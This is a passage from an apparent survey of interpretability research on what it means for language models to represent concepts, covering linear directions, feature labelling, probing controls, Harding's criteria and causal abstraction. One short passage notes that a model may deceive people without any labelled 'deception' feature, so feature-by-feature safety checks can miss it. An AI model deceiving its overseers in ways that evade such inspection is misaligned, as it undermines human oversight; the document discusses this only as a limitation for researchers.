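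Other papers rely on the word without defining it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls a feature "the fundamental unit of neural network representations" in its section on defining the field, but that section doesn't explain what makes something a representation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a description, in terms people understand, of a pattern that a model "has learned to represent". To apply this definition, we would already need to know what representing is. The definition also makes every concept describable in terms people understand, whereas Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description.

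Replacing "represents" with another verb rarely makes the meaning clearer. "Encodes" can mean that a probe can decode something from a model's activations, but McCoy and colleagues write that part of a vector "encoded" the Golden Gate Bridge and cite the effect of amplifying that part. "Tracks" suggests following something as it changes, yet Barez and colleagues also use it for neurons that respond to quotation marks or line length. They also write about the "semantic meaning" of activations. Baker and colleagues' starting definition covers both states that have "content or meaning" and states that refer to something, so a reader could take evidence of decoding as evidence of reference.

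Barez and colleagues are much clearer about what to measure when they describe a particular case. They would say that a neuron corresponds to the concept *blue* if it is strongly active whenever the word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and moves the output towards or away from blue things when researchers change it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Park and colleagues found at least three ideas behind the informal claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Two are the probing and steering claims in the table. The third is about differences between word vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "woman" gives roughly the same direction as subtracting "king" from "queen". Later formal work builds on their 2023 paper, which proves when a direction with one of these properties also has the others.

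Their account starts at the end of the model. The model has turned the text so far into a vector, λ, and it has a fixed vector, γ, for each word in its vocabulary. It scores a word by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives λ·γ. The word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that can vary while everything else stays the same. They specify the concept male–female with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". A direction represents the concept in the output space, which contains the word vectors, if subtracting the male word's vector from the female word's vector gives a positive multiple of that direction for every pair.

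An invented example in two dimensions shows how this works. Let the word vectors be:

- "king": [1, 1]
- "queen": [3, 1]
- "roi" (French for king): [2, 2]
- "reine" (French for queen): [4, 2]

Going from the male word to the female one adds [2, 0] in both languages, so [2, 0] represents male–female in the output space. Going from English to French adds [1, 1] for both sexes.

Suppose the context "He is the monarch of England," has the vector λ = [−1, −2]. "King" scores −3 and "queen" scores −5, a difference of −2, so if the next word is one of the two, the probability of "queen" is 12%. The dot product of λ and the direction [2, 0] is also −2, so we could have computed this probability without scoring either word.

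This theorem connects the output-space definition to probing. For any context, the log-odds of the female word over the male word equal the dot product of λ and the direction, times a positive number that depends on the pair. (The paper describes this in words as the probability of "king", but its formula gives the probability of "queen".) If the French texts in a probe's training data were mostly about men, the probe could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness. A direction defined by word pairs has the advantage that it would not pick up that correlation.

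Steering with the same direction, by adding [2, 0] to λ, gives [1, −2]. This raises the probability of a female word from 12% to 88%, but it also raises the probability of a French word, among these four, from 5% to 27%, because [2, 0] and [1, 1] are not at right angles. Adding [2, −2], which is at right angles to [1, 1], gives [1, −4]. This also raises the probability of a female word to 88% but leaves that of a French word at 5%.

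Park and colleagues' definition for the input space, where the context vectors are, picks out directions like [2, −2]. They compare pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts should differ in how probable they make a female word, but not in the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of sex. A direction represents male–female in the input space if the difference between the vectors of two such contexts is always a positive multiple of it. Park and colleagues prove that adding this direction to a context vector makes the female word more probable relative to the male one without changing the probabilities of the independent concepts.

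The concept now has two directions, [2, 0] for reading and [2, −2] for steering. An inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, relates them. Two vectors count as being at right angles when that number is 0. The ordinary rule for [a, b] and [c, d] is ac + bd. Park and colleagues use a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are always at right angles. In our example, ac − ad − bc + 5bd works, since it gives 0 for [2, 0] and [1, 1]. Setting [a, b] to the reading direction, [2, 0], turns this rule into 2c − 2d, which is the ordinary product of [c, d] with the steering direction, [2, −2].

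They can choose the rule because training doesn't fix the ordinary angles. We could stretch or shear all the word vectors and make a compensating change to the context vectors, and the model would assign every word the same probability as before. So the ordinary angle between two concept directions need not have anything to do with how the concepts are related.

Park and colleagues estimate the rule from the word vectors of Meta's LLaMA-2, because nobody has enough word pairs to construct it by hand for a real model. They assume that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept helps little in predicting the value of an independent one. They found common directions for various concepts and used word pairs to build probes and steering vectors.

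The theorems concern the last vector before the output and two-valued concepts that can be read from the next word. The word "queen" shows that a monarch is female, but no single next word settles whether a character is desperate, so the proofs don't directly cover vectors like Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" vector. The proofs also connect reading with steering, but they don't show what would make a state wrong about the monarch's sex, and the strong sense of "represents" requires an account of such errors.

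### Fillers and roles

Later definitions allow features other than directions. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure in activation space, such as a curved surface, as a feature if it predicts the concept and affects the behaviour associated with it.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, keep the linear algebra but add structure. They interpret the linear hypothesis as the claim that an activation vector is a sum of concept vectors, which Park and colleagues' definitions don't require. A plain sum loses order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. It therefore can't describe a network that reverses sequences, which has to distinguish 1, 7 from 7, 1.

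We could give every combination of number and position its own vector. For sequences of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20, that takes 120 vectors, and nothing would connect "7 in first place" with "7 in second place". Zhang and McCoy instead use tensor product representations, a more precise version of the proposal, described earlier, that networks combine each word with its role. Each number (a filler) has one vector and each position (a role) has another, so 26 are enough. To combine a filler with a role, we multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers, and then we add the grids. Suppose the vector for the number 1 is [1, 2] and the vector for 7 is [3, 1]. With [1, 0] for first place and [0, 1] for second, the two sequences come out differently:

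- 1, 7 has the rows [1, 3] and [2, 1].
- 7, 1 has the rows [3, 1] and [1, 2].

This structure also explains why the simpler hypothesis has worked so well. If we subtract the encoding of 2, 1, 7 from that of 2, 5, 7, everything cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place. Subtracting 3, 1, 0 from 3, 5, 0 leaves the same difference, as happens with "king" and "queen". A linear probe for the second number works because multiplying the grid by a suitable vector for second place returns the filler stored there. Unlike in the simpler hypothesis, though, the vector that the number 7 adds depends on its position.

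To test whether real networks fit this form, Zhang and McCoy trained encoders of this kind to imitate the networks' activations. For small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences, the imitations captured about 94% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the imitations, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the imitations captured over 90% of the variation in models designed to produce sentence vectors, and over 60% in large language models.

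These are good results for an explicit formula, but the test was favourable because every sentence followed the same template and the researchers specified the roles in advance. We don't yet know which roles, if any, a language model uses for ordinary text. The lower figure for large language models also means they may have a good deal of structure that the formula doesn't capture.

### How a feature gets its name

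Many of the features that researchers discuss come from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The directions don't come with names, so researchers usually name one by collecting the passages of text that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common.

Language models now do much of this work. Feldhus and Kopf trace the method to a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write a description for every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In Feldhus and Kopf's example, the top passages mention childhood memories, an appreciation for the power of science, and a rewarding career, and the resulting description is "Personal experiences or opinions".

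Bills and colleagues then tested each description by having a language model use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a new text. They scored the description by how well these predictions correlated with the neuron's real activity. Only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some of them may have no good short description. This is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. But the method has other problems that a better choice of unit doesn't fix. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the description. They add that a different prompt can produce a different label for the same feature, and that the descriptions are often too broad. A label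 based on top passages also covers only what activates a feature, so some studies also steer with the feature to check whether its effects fit the label.

The best-known label is "Golden Gate Bridge", given to a feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that these responses alone wouldn't justify the name, because a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would respond to the same things. To rule this out, Templeton and colleagues checked whether anything else activated the feature as strongly. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks sometimes activated it weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest activations.

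They also held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Before this change, the model answered that it was an AI and had no physical form when asked about it. Afterwards, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its towers and orange colour.

Beckmann and Queloz consider the sceptical objection that any model that predicts text efficiently will need internal variables that correlate with things in the world, so finding one that correlates with the bridge doesn't show that it is about the bridge. They reply that the steering result shows the model uses the feature to produce its output, so the feature is more than a passive correlate. This answers only part of the objection, because a direction that simply made the model more likely to mention the bridge could produce the same result, and the intervention pushed the feature far outside its normal range.

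"The Golden Gate Bridge feature" is therefore primarily the researchers' name for a direction, based on what activates it. The tests show that the name fits, but they don't settle whether the feature's weak response to another bridge is a mistake, a sign of resemblance, or part of what the feature stands for. The name can't settle this either, because the researchers chose it after seeing the responses.

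### Whether every representation is a nameable direction

Results like these are good evidence that networks represent some concepts as directions. The strong feature hypothesis goes much further and holds that a network computes entirely with directions, each of which stands for something a person could name. If so, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the model completely. Few researchers would defend this outright, but a plan to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one depends on something close to it.

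The idea depends on there being a fact about which concepts are basic. It's hard to say whether "dog" is one concept or a bundle of breeds, and sparse autoencoders don't settle the question, because they produce a few coarse features or many fine ones depending on the experimenter's choices. Williams and colleagues, who note that researchers have no principled way to choose, suggest that there may be no single correct decomposition and that different ones may suit different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

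A longer list of features can even make a network harder to understand. In Zhang and McCoy's number sequences, a large sparse autoencoder might learn a separate feature for each of the 120 combinations of number and position. Each feature could have a clear label, such as "7 in third place", but the list wouldn't show that the network builds all 120 combinations from 26 parts.

Some directions may also have no good name. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, and a network could keep one in its activations. The passages where the counter is at three might have nothing obvious in common, so the usual method would give it a bad label or none. The counter would make sense only to someone who understood the procedure. Barez and colleagues observe that most research concentrates on concepts people readily understand. The named features are therefore a biased sample of the features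 in networks.

A system can also know something without any part of it representing that knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point against the assumption that all computation needs explicit representations. A chess program might rank one move above another after searching thousands of possible continuations. It must record that ranking somewhere, but it may have no state that stands for the reason. Nor can every ability depend on an internal statement of a rule. A program that looked up how knights move would still need to apply the rule it found, and at some point it must be able to do so without looking up another rule.

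We can label a feature without explaining how the model computes it. If we say that a model recognises Arabic with its "Arabic feature", we have said where the result is, but we still need to find out whether the model checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet or analyses the grammar.

The success of sparse autoencoders is weaker support for the strong hypothesis than it may seem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using one assumes that features are linear and that only a few are active at a time. The method will describe activations in those terms whether or not the network works that way. Even a direction with a clear effect may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. Researchers have found one that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

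Failures are hard to interpret too. Fabien looked for a direction for the American political left and right in the model GPT-J and got poor results. He thought his training sentences might have been too few or too noisy, or that the model might have no clear direction for the concept.

Defenders of the strong hypothesis can reply that it is a useful approximation, and that a counter without a name would still be a direction. The second reply gives up the claim that people can name everything on the list. Defenders could also count curved surfaces and combinations of fillers and roles as features. But the more structures "feature" covers, the harder it is to find evidence against the hypothesis, and the less we would learn from a simple list of directions.

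If safety researchers find a direction that reliably makes a model deceive people, they have learned something important, even if most of what the model does has no such direction. But if they search all the labelled features and find none about deception, the model may still deceive people, because its tendency to do so may not have a direction of its own.

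## What decoding shows

Training a probe is one of the easiest ways to look for a property inside a network, and it can find properties that nobody has matched to a named feature. Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. We run the model on several thousand sentences, record its activation vector at one layer for each noun and verb, and label each vector as a noun or a verb. We set some of the sentences aside for testing and train the probe on the vectors from the rest.

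A linear probe has one number, called a weight, for each entry in the vector. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the word is a noun. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct labels get higher probabilities. We then count how often the probe is right about words in the sentences we set aside, though many of those words also appeared in the training sentences.

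A good score shows that the activations carry information about the label. Suppose a probe classifies words as nouns or verbs, and the two are equally common. Without the probe, we have one bit of uncertainty about each label. If the probe is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, its predictions leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits about the label. A better probe might extract more.

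A low probe score shows much less than a high one. A linear probe, for example, can fail because the information is in a form it can't decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Information that nobody uses

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a street map of Toronto to show why carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. But the ink makes no difference to how someone finds their way with the map, so for navigation the map doesn't represent the ink.

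Activations also preserve most of the information in the input, a lot of it incidental, so a powerful enough probe can decode much of what a person could infer from the text. The later layers never receive the probe's output, and they may not use the part of the activation that the probe relies on.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe for a distinction between vision and language was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. The causal effect, however, was concentrated at a single layer, which could not be identified from the probe's accuracy.

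Even a probe for truth can rely largely on features that matter little to the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break the direction of a true-or-false probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. It ranks these features by how closely each matches the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to each. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

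### When the probe learns the task itself

Even if the network does use information about nouns and verbs, the probe may have got its score some other way. Imagine that our probe is right 90% of the time. As a check, we toss a coin for every word in the vocabulary and label the word "heads" or "tails" wherever it appears. We train an identical probe on these labels, and it scores 85% on new sentences. (These numbers are invented.)

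The language model can't have learned our coin tosses, so the second probe must have identified which word each activation came from and memorised that word's toss. The first probe could have memorised parts of speech in the same way, since "river" is nearly always a noun. Guessing would score 50%, so memorisation might account for as many as 35 of the first probe's 40 points above guessing. We can't be sure that it does, because a probe that can memorise may still have found a real pattern. But a smaller probe that scored 88% on parts of speech and 55% on coin tosses would be much better evidence that the activations separate nouns from verbs in general.

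Hewitt and Liang introduced this check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) and called the difference between the two scores selectivity. They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using a standard collection of news text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping common tags common. They compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated patterns.

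| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

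The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately and combined them. If so, the probe produced the combined category itself rather than finding it in the activations.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which improves its accuracy but reveals little about how ELMo handles parts of speech.

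Later researchers questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests indicated that the probe was highly selective. The paper concludes that the activations may help with random tags, in which case the control score doesn't measure the probe alone.

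Researchers also disagree about what probes are for. If we only want to know whether information is present, we should use the most powerful probe available, even if it memorises words, because that is also a way of extracting information from activations. But the answer will nearly always be yes, since the original text contains the information too. Control tasks help with the narrower question of whether the network has put the information into a form that is easy to read. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a method by Voita and Titov that measures the effort directly, taking into account how complex a probe must be, or how much training data it needs, to predict well.

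### Controls in recent studies

Probing studies still use Hewitt and Liang's method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random part-of-speech tags to words, as they did. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends the idea to probes that predict a number, such as how common a word is.

In other studies, probes may use position as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation comes. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by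 an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Several studies use a simpler but much less informative control, shuffling the training labels at random without tying them to words or positions. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes on 13 models to sort inputs into three classes according to the evidence the model has been given. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with real labels and about 33%, or chance, with shuffled ones. This confirms that the labels are related to the activations. But no probe, however powerful, can learn to predict new examples from labels that follow no pattern, so the control doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on what the probe itself learned.

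*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from this kind of control. It uses a probe that combines activations from many tokens to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers. This probe was right 87.98% of the time, while a linear probe was right 31.85% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, and the paper takes this as a sign that its probes were "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation". But a probe that could compute the answers itself would also have done no better than chance after training on random labels.

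Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the text is more informative, especially for a property like desperation. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trains probes to tell ten emotions apart:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Classifier that sees only the words | 54.6% |
| Best probe on the model's activations | 63.6% |

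The probe beats the shuffled control by 53 points but the word-based classifier by only 9. Most of the 53-point lead could therefore come from vocabulary, although the remaining 9 points suggest that the model's processing also contributes. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires some of its own probes to beat a similar classifier by at least 10 points, which this emotion probe would narrowly fail to do.

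A poorly chosen baseline can make a probe look informative when it isn't. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will avoid certain ingredients. One probe scored 77.4%, well above the 65.0% that comes from always guessing the most common label. But a predictor with no information about the particular dish can also score 77.4%. The best probe beat this tougher baseline by 6.4 points, and asking the model which ingredients it would use beat it by 10.4.

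Researchers can also run the same probe on a network that has never been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. The model's activations still depended on the words, even though it had learned nothing about them. The paper recommends comparing findings with a randomised network, as *Inside the Loop* (2026) does. The probes in that study came within 0.008 of chance on an untrained model, so their success on the trained model must depend on what that model learned.

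### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses probes as part of a more demanding test. She considers the whole pattern of activations that a network produces at one place as it works through the inputs of a task. She suggests that this pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
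- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The first criterion requires the activations to vary with the property in a way that the system could exploit. The second connects the information to the system's successes, and the third lets us explain some of its failures. Harding chooses criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and treats them as components that different theories of representation could adapt, not as a new theory.

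She illustrates the criteria with an imaginary error by BERT, an older language model, after it has been trained to detect ungrammatical sentences. BERT labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know whether BERT represents parts of speech at all and, if so, whether it represented "waltzes" as a verb.

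The test for Information is an ordinary probe for parts of speech. The pattern passes if the probe's average error on new inputs is below a threshold we have chosen.

The test for Use is harder, because we don't know how BERT's later layers read the activations. Harding's solution is to train several probes and treat them as stand-ins for the ways the later layers might plausibly do it. Control tasks are useful here, because the later layers presumably don't look up parts of speech in a memorised list, and a probe that could is a poor stand-in. The test then has three steps:

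1. Choose an input that the model handles correctly, and train probes for the property and for other properties that might affect the output.
2. Change the activation so that all the probes for the property become less certain, while the predictions of the other probes stay about the same.
3. Run the rest of the network and see whether its output gets worse in the way we would expect if it had lost that information.

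For example, a model may continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have probably disturbed something else.

To test for Misrepresentation, we start with a sentence that BERT gets wrong. We change BERT's activation so that the probes' predictions move towards "noun", the correct label for "waltzes", and again leave the other probes' predictions unchanged. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead transfer information about a property into an activation that lacks it, and check whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the input for one that has the property. This shows that an activation can cause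 errors in later layers, but only Harding's version tests whether misrepresentation explains a mistake the model actually made.

The Use and Misrepresentation tests both depend on what counts as good output, which the researcher decides by specifying the task. As with the cat detector and the foxes, the same response can be a mistake under one task and correct under another. Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task, and that her criteria do little to explain what gives a state one determinate content.

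Yetman objects to tying representation to success. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using the map. He requires only that the information enable robust behaviour related to the property, and he doesn't include misrepresentation among his conditions. His example also suggests a gap in Harding's Use test. If a model used accurate information to give consistently bad answers, removing the information might not make the answers worse.

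### Which experiments pass which tests

Harding treats her tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate, since nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Most of the probes in this section pass the Information test at some reasonable threshold, including Hewitt and Liang's linear probe and the emotion probe. Their scores don't show whether the other two criteria are met.

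Amnesic probing comes closer to testing Use. Researchers train a linear probe to find a property, remove the part of the activations the probe relies on, and repeat with new probes until linear probes can no longer find the property. They then see how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the method, compared the effect with that of removing a random part of the same size. Harding cautions that a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, so the model's later layers might be able to as well. The procedure can also remove information about other properties.

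The experiment on Gemma's truth probe provides partial evidence of Use. Some of the features behind the probe affect the model's answers, but many do not. The researchers checked that the model's output stayed coherent after they removed features, which is a weaker check than confirming that the model's information about other properties was unchanged.

Harding says that misrepresentation has received little explicit attention in this field. The closest existing method adjusts an activation in small steps until a probe predicts the correct label. It normally uses only one probe and doesn't prevent other properties from changing, though Harding suggests penalizing changes in other probes' predictions. Swapping in an activation from another input is simpler, but it assumes the new activation correctly represents its own input, which is part of what we are trying to find out.

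Decoding alone can therefore support only the weak sense of "represents". With good controls, it can also show that training has made the information easy to extract, which is enough for Baker and colleagues' Level 2. It can't establish the strong sense, and the probe's mistakes don't change that. If a probe labels "waltzes" a verb, the model may have misrepresented the word, or the probe may have misread an accurate activation. To tell which happened, we have to change the activation and see what the model does.

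## What intervention shows

The easiest place to see what an intervention shows is a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network takes four whole numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and must output whether "*a* = *b*" has the same truth value as "*c* = *d*". For 1, 1, 2, 3 the right answer is false, because only the first pair is equal. For 4, 5, 7, 8 it is true, because neither pair is equal.

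Psychologists have given versions of this task to children and chimpanzees, because it requires a judgement about a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes a hand-built network for it, which we can adapt slightly. Its first layer has four units:

- Unit 1 is *a* − *b*, or 0 if that is negative.
- Unit 2 is *b* − *a*, or 0 if that is negative.
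- Unit 3 is *c* − *d*, or 0 if that is negative.
- Unit 4 is *d* − *c*, or 0 if that is negative.

Let *p* be the sum of units 1 and 2, which is the gap between *a* and *b*, and let *q* be the sum of units 3 and 4. The rest of the network computes |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*) and answers "true" if the result is zero or less. For the input 1, 1, 2, 3, the units are 0, 0, 0, 1, the result is 0.01, and the answer is "false". The network answers correctly for every input made up of numbers from 1 to 100.

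### Removing, adding and swapping

To ablate the first two units, we set them to zero. On the input 4, 5, 6, 6 the units are normally 0, 1, 0, 0 and the network correctly answers "false". With the ablation, all four units are 0 and the answer becomes "true", so the network was using those two units. On 1, 1, 2, 3 the same ablation changes nothing, because both units were already zero. In this network, zeros in the first two units mean "*a* and *b* are equal", so the ablation overwrote the information with one particular value instead of deleting it. In a real network, researchers often don't know what information a zero would carry to the later layers.

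An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that language models have backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate another component. A model could therefore depend on a state in ordinary use and still perform well without it.

To steer the network on 1, 1, 2, 3, we could add 1 to unit 2. The units become 0, 1, 0, 1 and the answer changes to "true". But we could get the same answer by subtracting 1 from the final result, and that number doesn't separately record whether *a* equals *b*. So we can't determine what a state is about just from being able to control the output by changing it.

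Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point about claims that a model "represents honesty" because adding some direction makes it more honest. They accept that such a result identifies a way to control behaviour, but the direction might mix several concepts or work by a shortcut that the model doesn't use without the intervention. To support the claim that the model represents honesty, they would want evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text, affects little else, and ideally has effects that fit an account of the rest of the computation. The same caution applies to steering with the "desperate" vector.

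Makelov and colleagues illustrate patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activation from that run, then insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

Joshi and colleagues say that a successful patch shows the component is sufficient to shift the output under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the component is necessary, or that no other component could have the same effect. A paper that calls the component "the mechanism" for recalling locations would need further evidence for both claims.

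### Matching a network to an algorithm

A patch is much more informative if we can predict exactly how the output should change. An obvious algorithm for the equality task computes whether *a* = *b* and whether *c* = *d*, then checks whether the two truth values agree. If the network follows this algorithm, replacing its state for whether *a* = *b* with the corresponding state from another input should have the same effect as replacing that truth value in the algorithm. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The input whose run we modify is the base, and the input that supplies the new state is the source.

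Take 1, 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6, 6 as the source:

1. We run the network on the source and record units 1 and 2, which are 0, 1.
2. We run it on the base, where all four units are 0, 0, 0, 1.
3. We replace the base's first two units with the source's, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, and let the network finish. The result is −1.98, so the answer is "true".

In the algorithm, "*a* = *b*" is true for the base and false for the source. After the swap it is false, and so is "*c* = *d*", which still comes from the base. The two truth values agree, so the algorithm's output is also true.

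The network normally outputs "false" for both inputs. The swap can't have worked by copying the source's answer, because that would have left the output unchanged.

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers make many swaps and report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps whose results match the algorithm's predictions. The table compares two guesses about which units hold the truth value of "*a* = *b*".

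| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Swapping units 1 and 2 | Swapping unit 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 6 | true | true | false |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 6, 6 | true | true | true |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 7, 7, 1, 2 | false | false | false |
| 8, 9, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | false | false | true |
| **Interchange accuracy** | | | **100%** | **50%** |

Unit 1 carries some information about whether *a* equals *b*, and changing it can change the answer. But it fails half of these tests because it responds to a difference only when *a* is larger than *b*.

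Causal abstraction is the general relation behind such tests. It requires a way of translating the network's states into the algorithm's states, which we can call τ, and a way of translating interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm, ω. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(the network run with *i*) = the algorithm run with ω(*i*).

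In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that we can't tell from this agreement alone where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate them, we also have to assign a separate part of the network to each variable, as we did with units 1 and 2.

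Units in trained networks rarely match an algorithm's variables so neatly. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the equality task and found no groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables. They did find a match after rotating the activation space, that is, describing the same activations with a new set of axes. An alignment map converts an activation into new coordinates in this way. Researchers swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and the map converts the result back. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

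### From causal role to content

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses this relation to support claims about what a network represents. It assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents (for example, that the network's four inputs stand for numbers) and addresses what gives a state between them its content.

In the algorithm, the variable for "*a* = *b*" depends on *a* and *b*, matches whether they are equal, and contributes to the final answer in a way that is correct only if it stands for their equality. These facts give us good reason to say that it represents whether they are equal. On this argument, a part of a network that stands in the same causal relations inherits that content, so units 1 and 2 would jointly represent whether *a* equals *b*. This goes further than Harding's Use criterion, because the algorithm specifies how each swap should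 change the output. It also lets us describe a network's failures as errors when the network departs from an algorithm it otherwise follows.

The argument can't explain how the inputs got their contents. If we don't already know what makes a model's token "Paris" stand for the city, finding an algorithm in the middle layers won't tell us.

What we can conclude from the argument also depends on which translations we allow. The paper describes a second circuit, which computes whether *a* = *b* but computes its final answer directly from all four numbers. No part of it computes whether *c* = *d*. We can still recover whether *c* = *d*, because "*c* = *d*" is true exactly when the truth value of "*a* = *b*" matches the final answer. For 1, 1, 2, 3, "*a* = *b*" is true and the answer is "false", so "*c* = *d*" must be false.

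With this translation, the second circuit counts as implementing the original algorithm. But to imitate a change to "*a* = *b*", we have to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, rather than just set one value. The paper grants that many people would deny that something working this way represents whether *c* equals *d*.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

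- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

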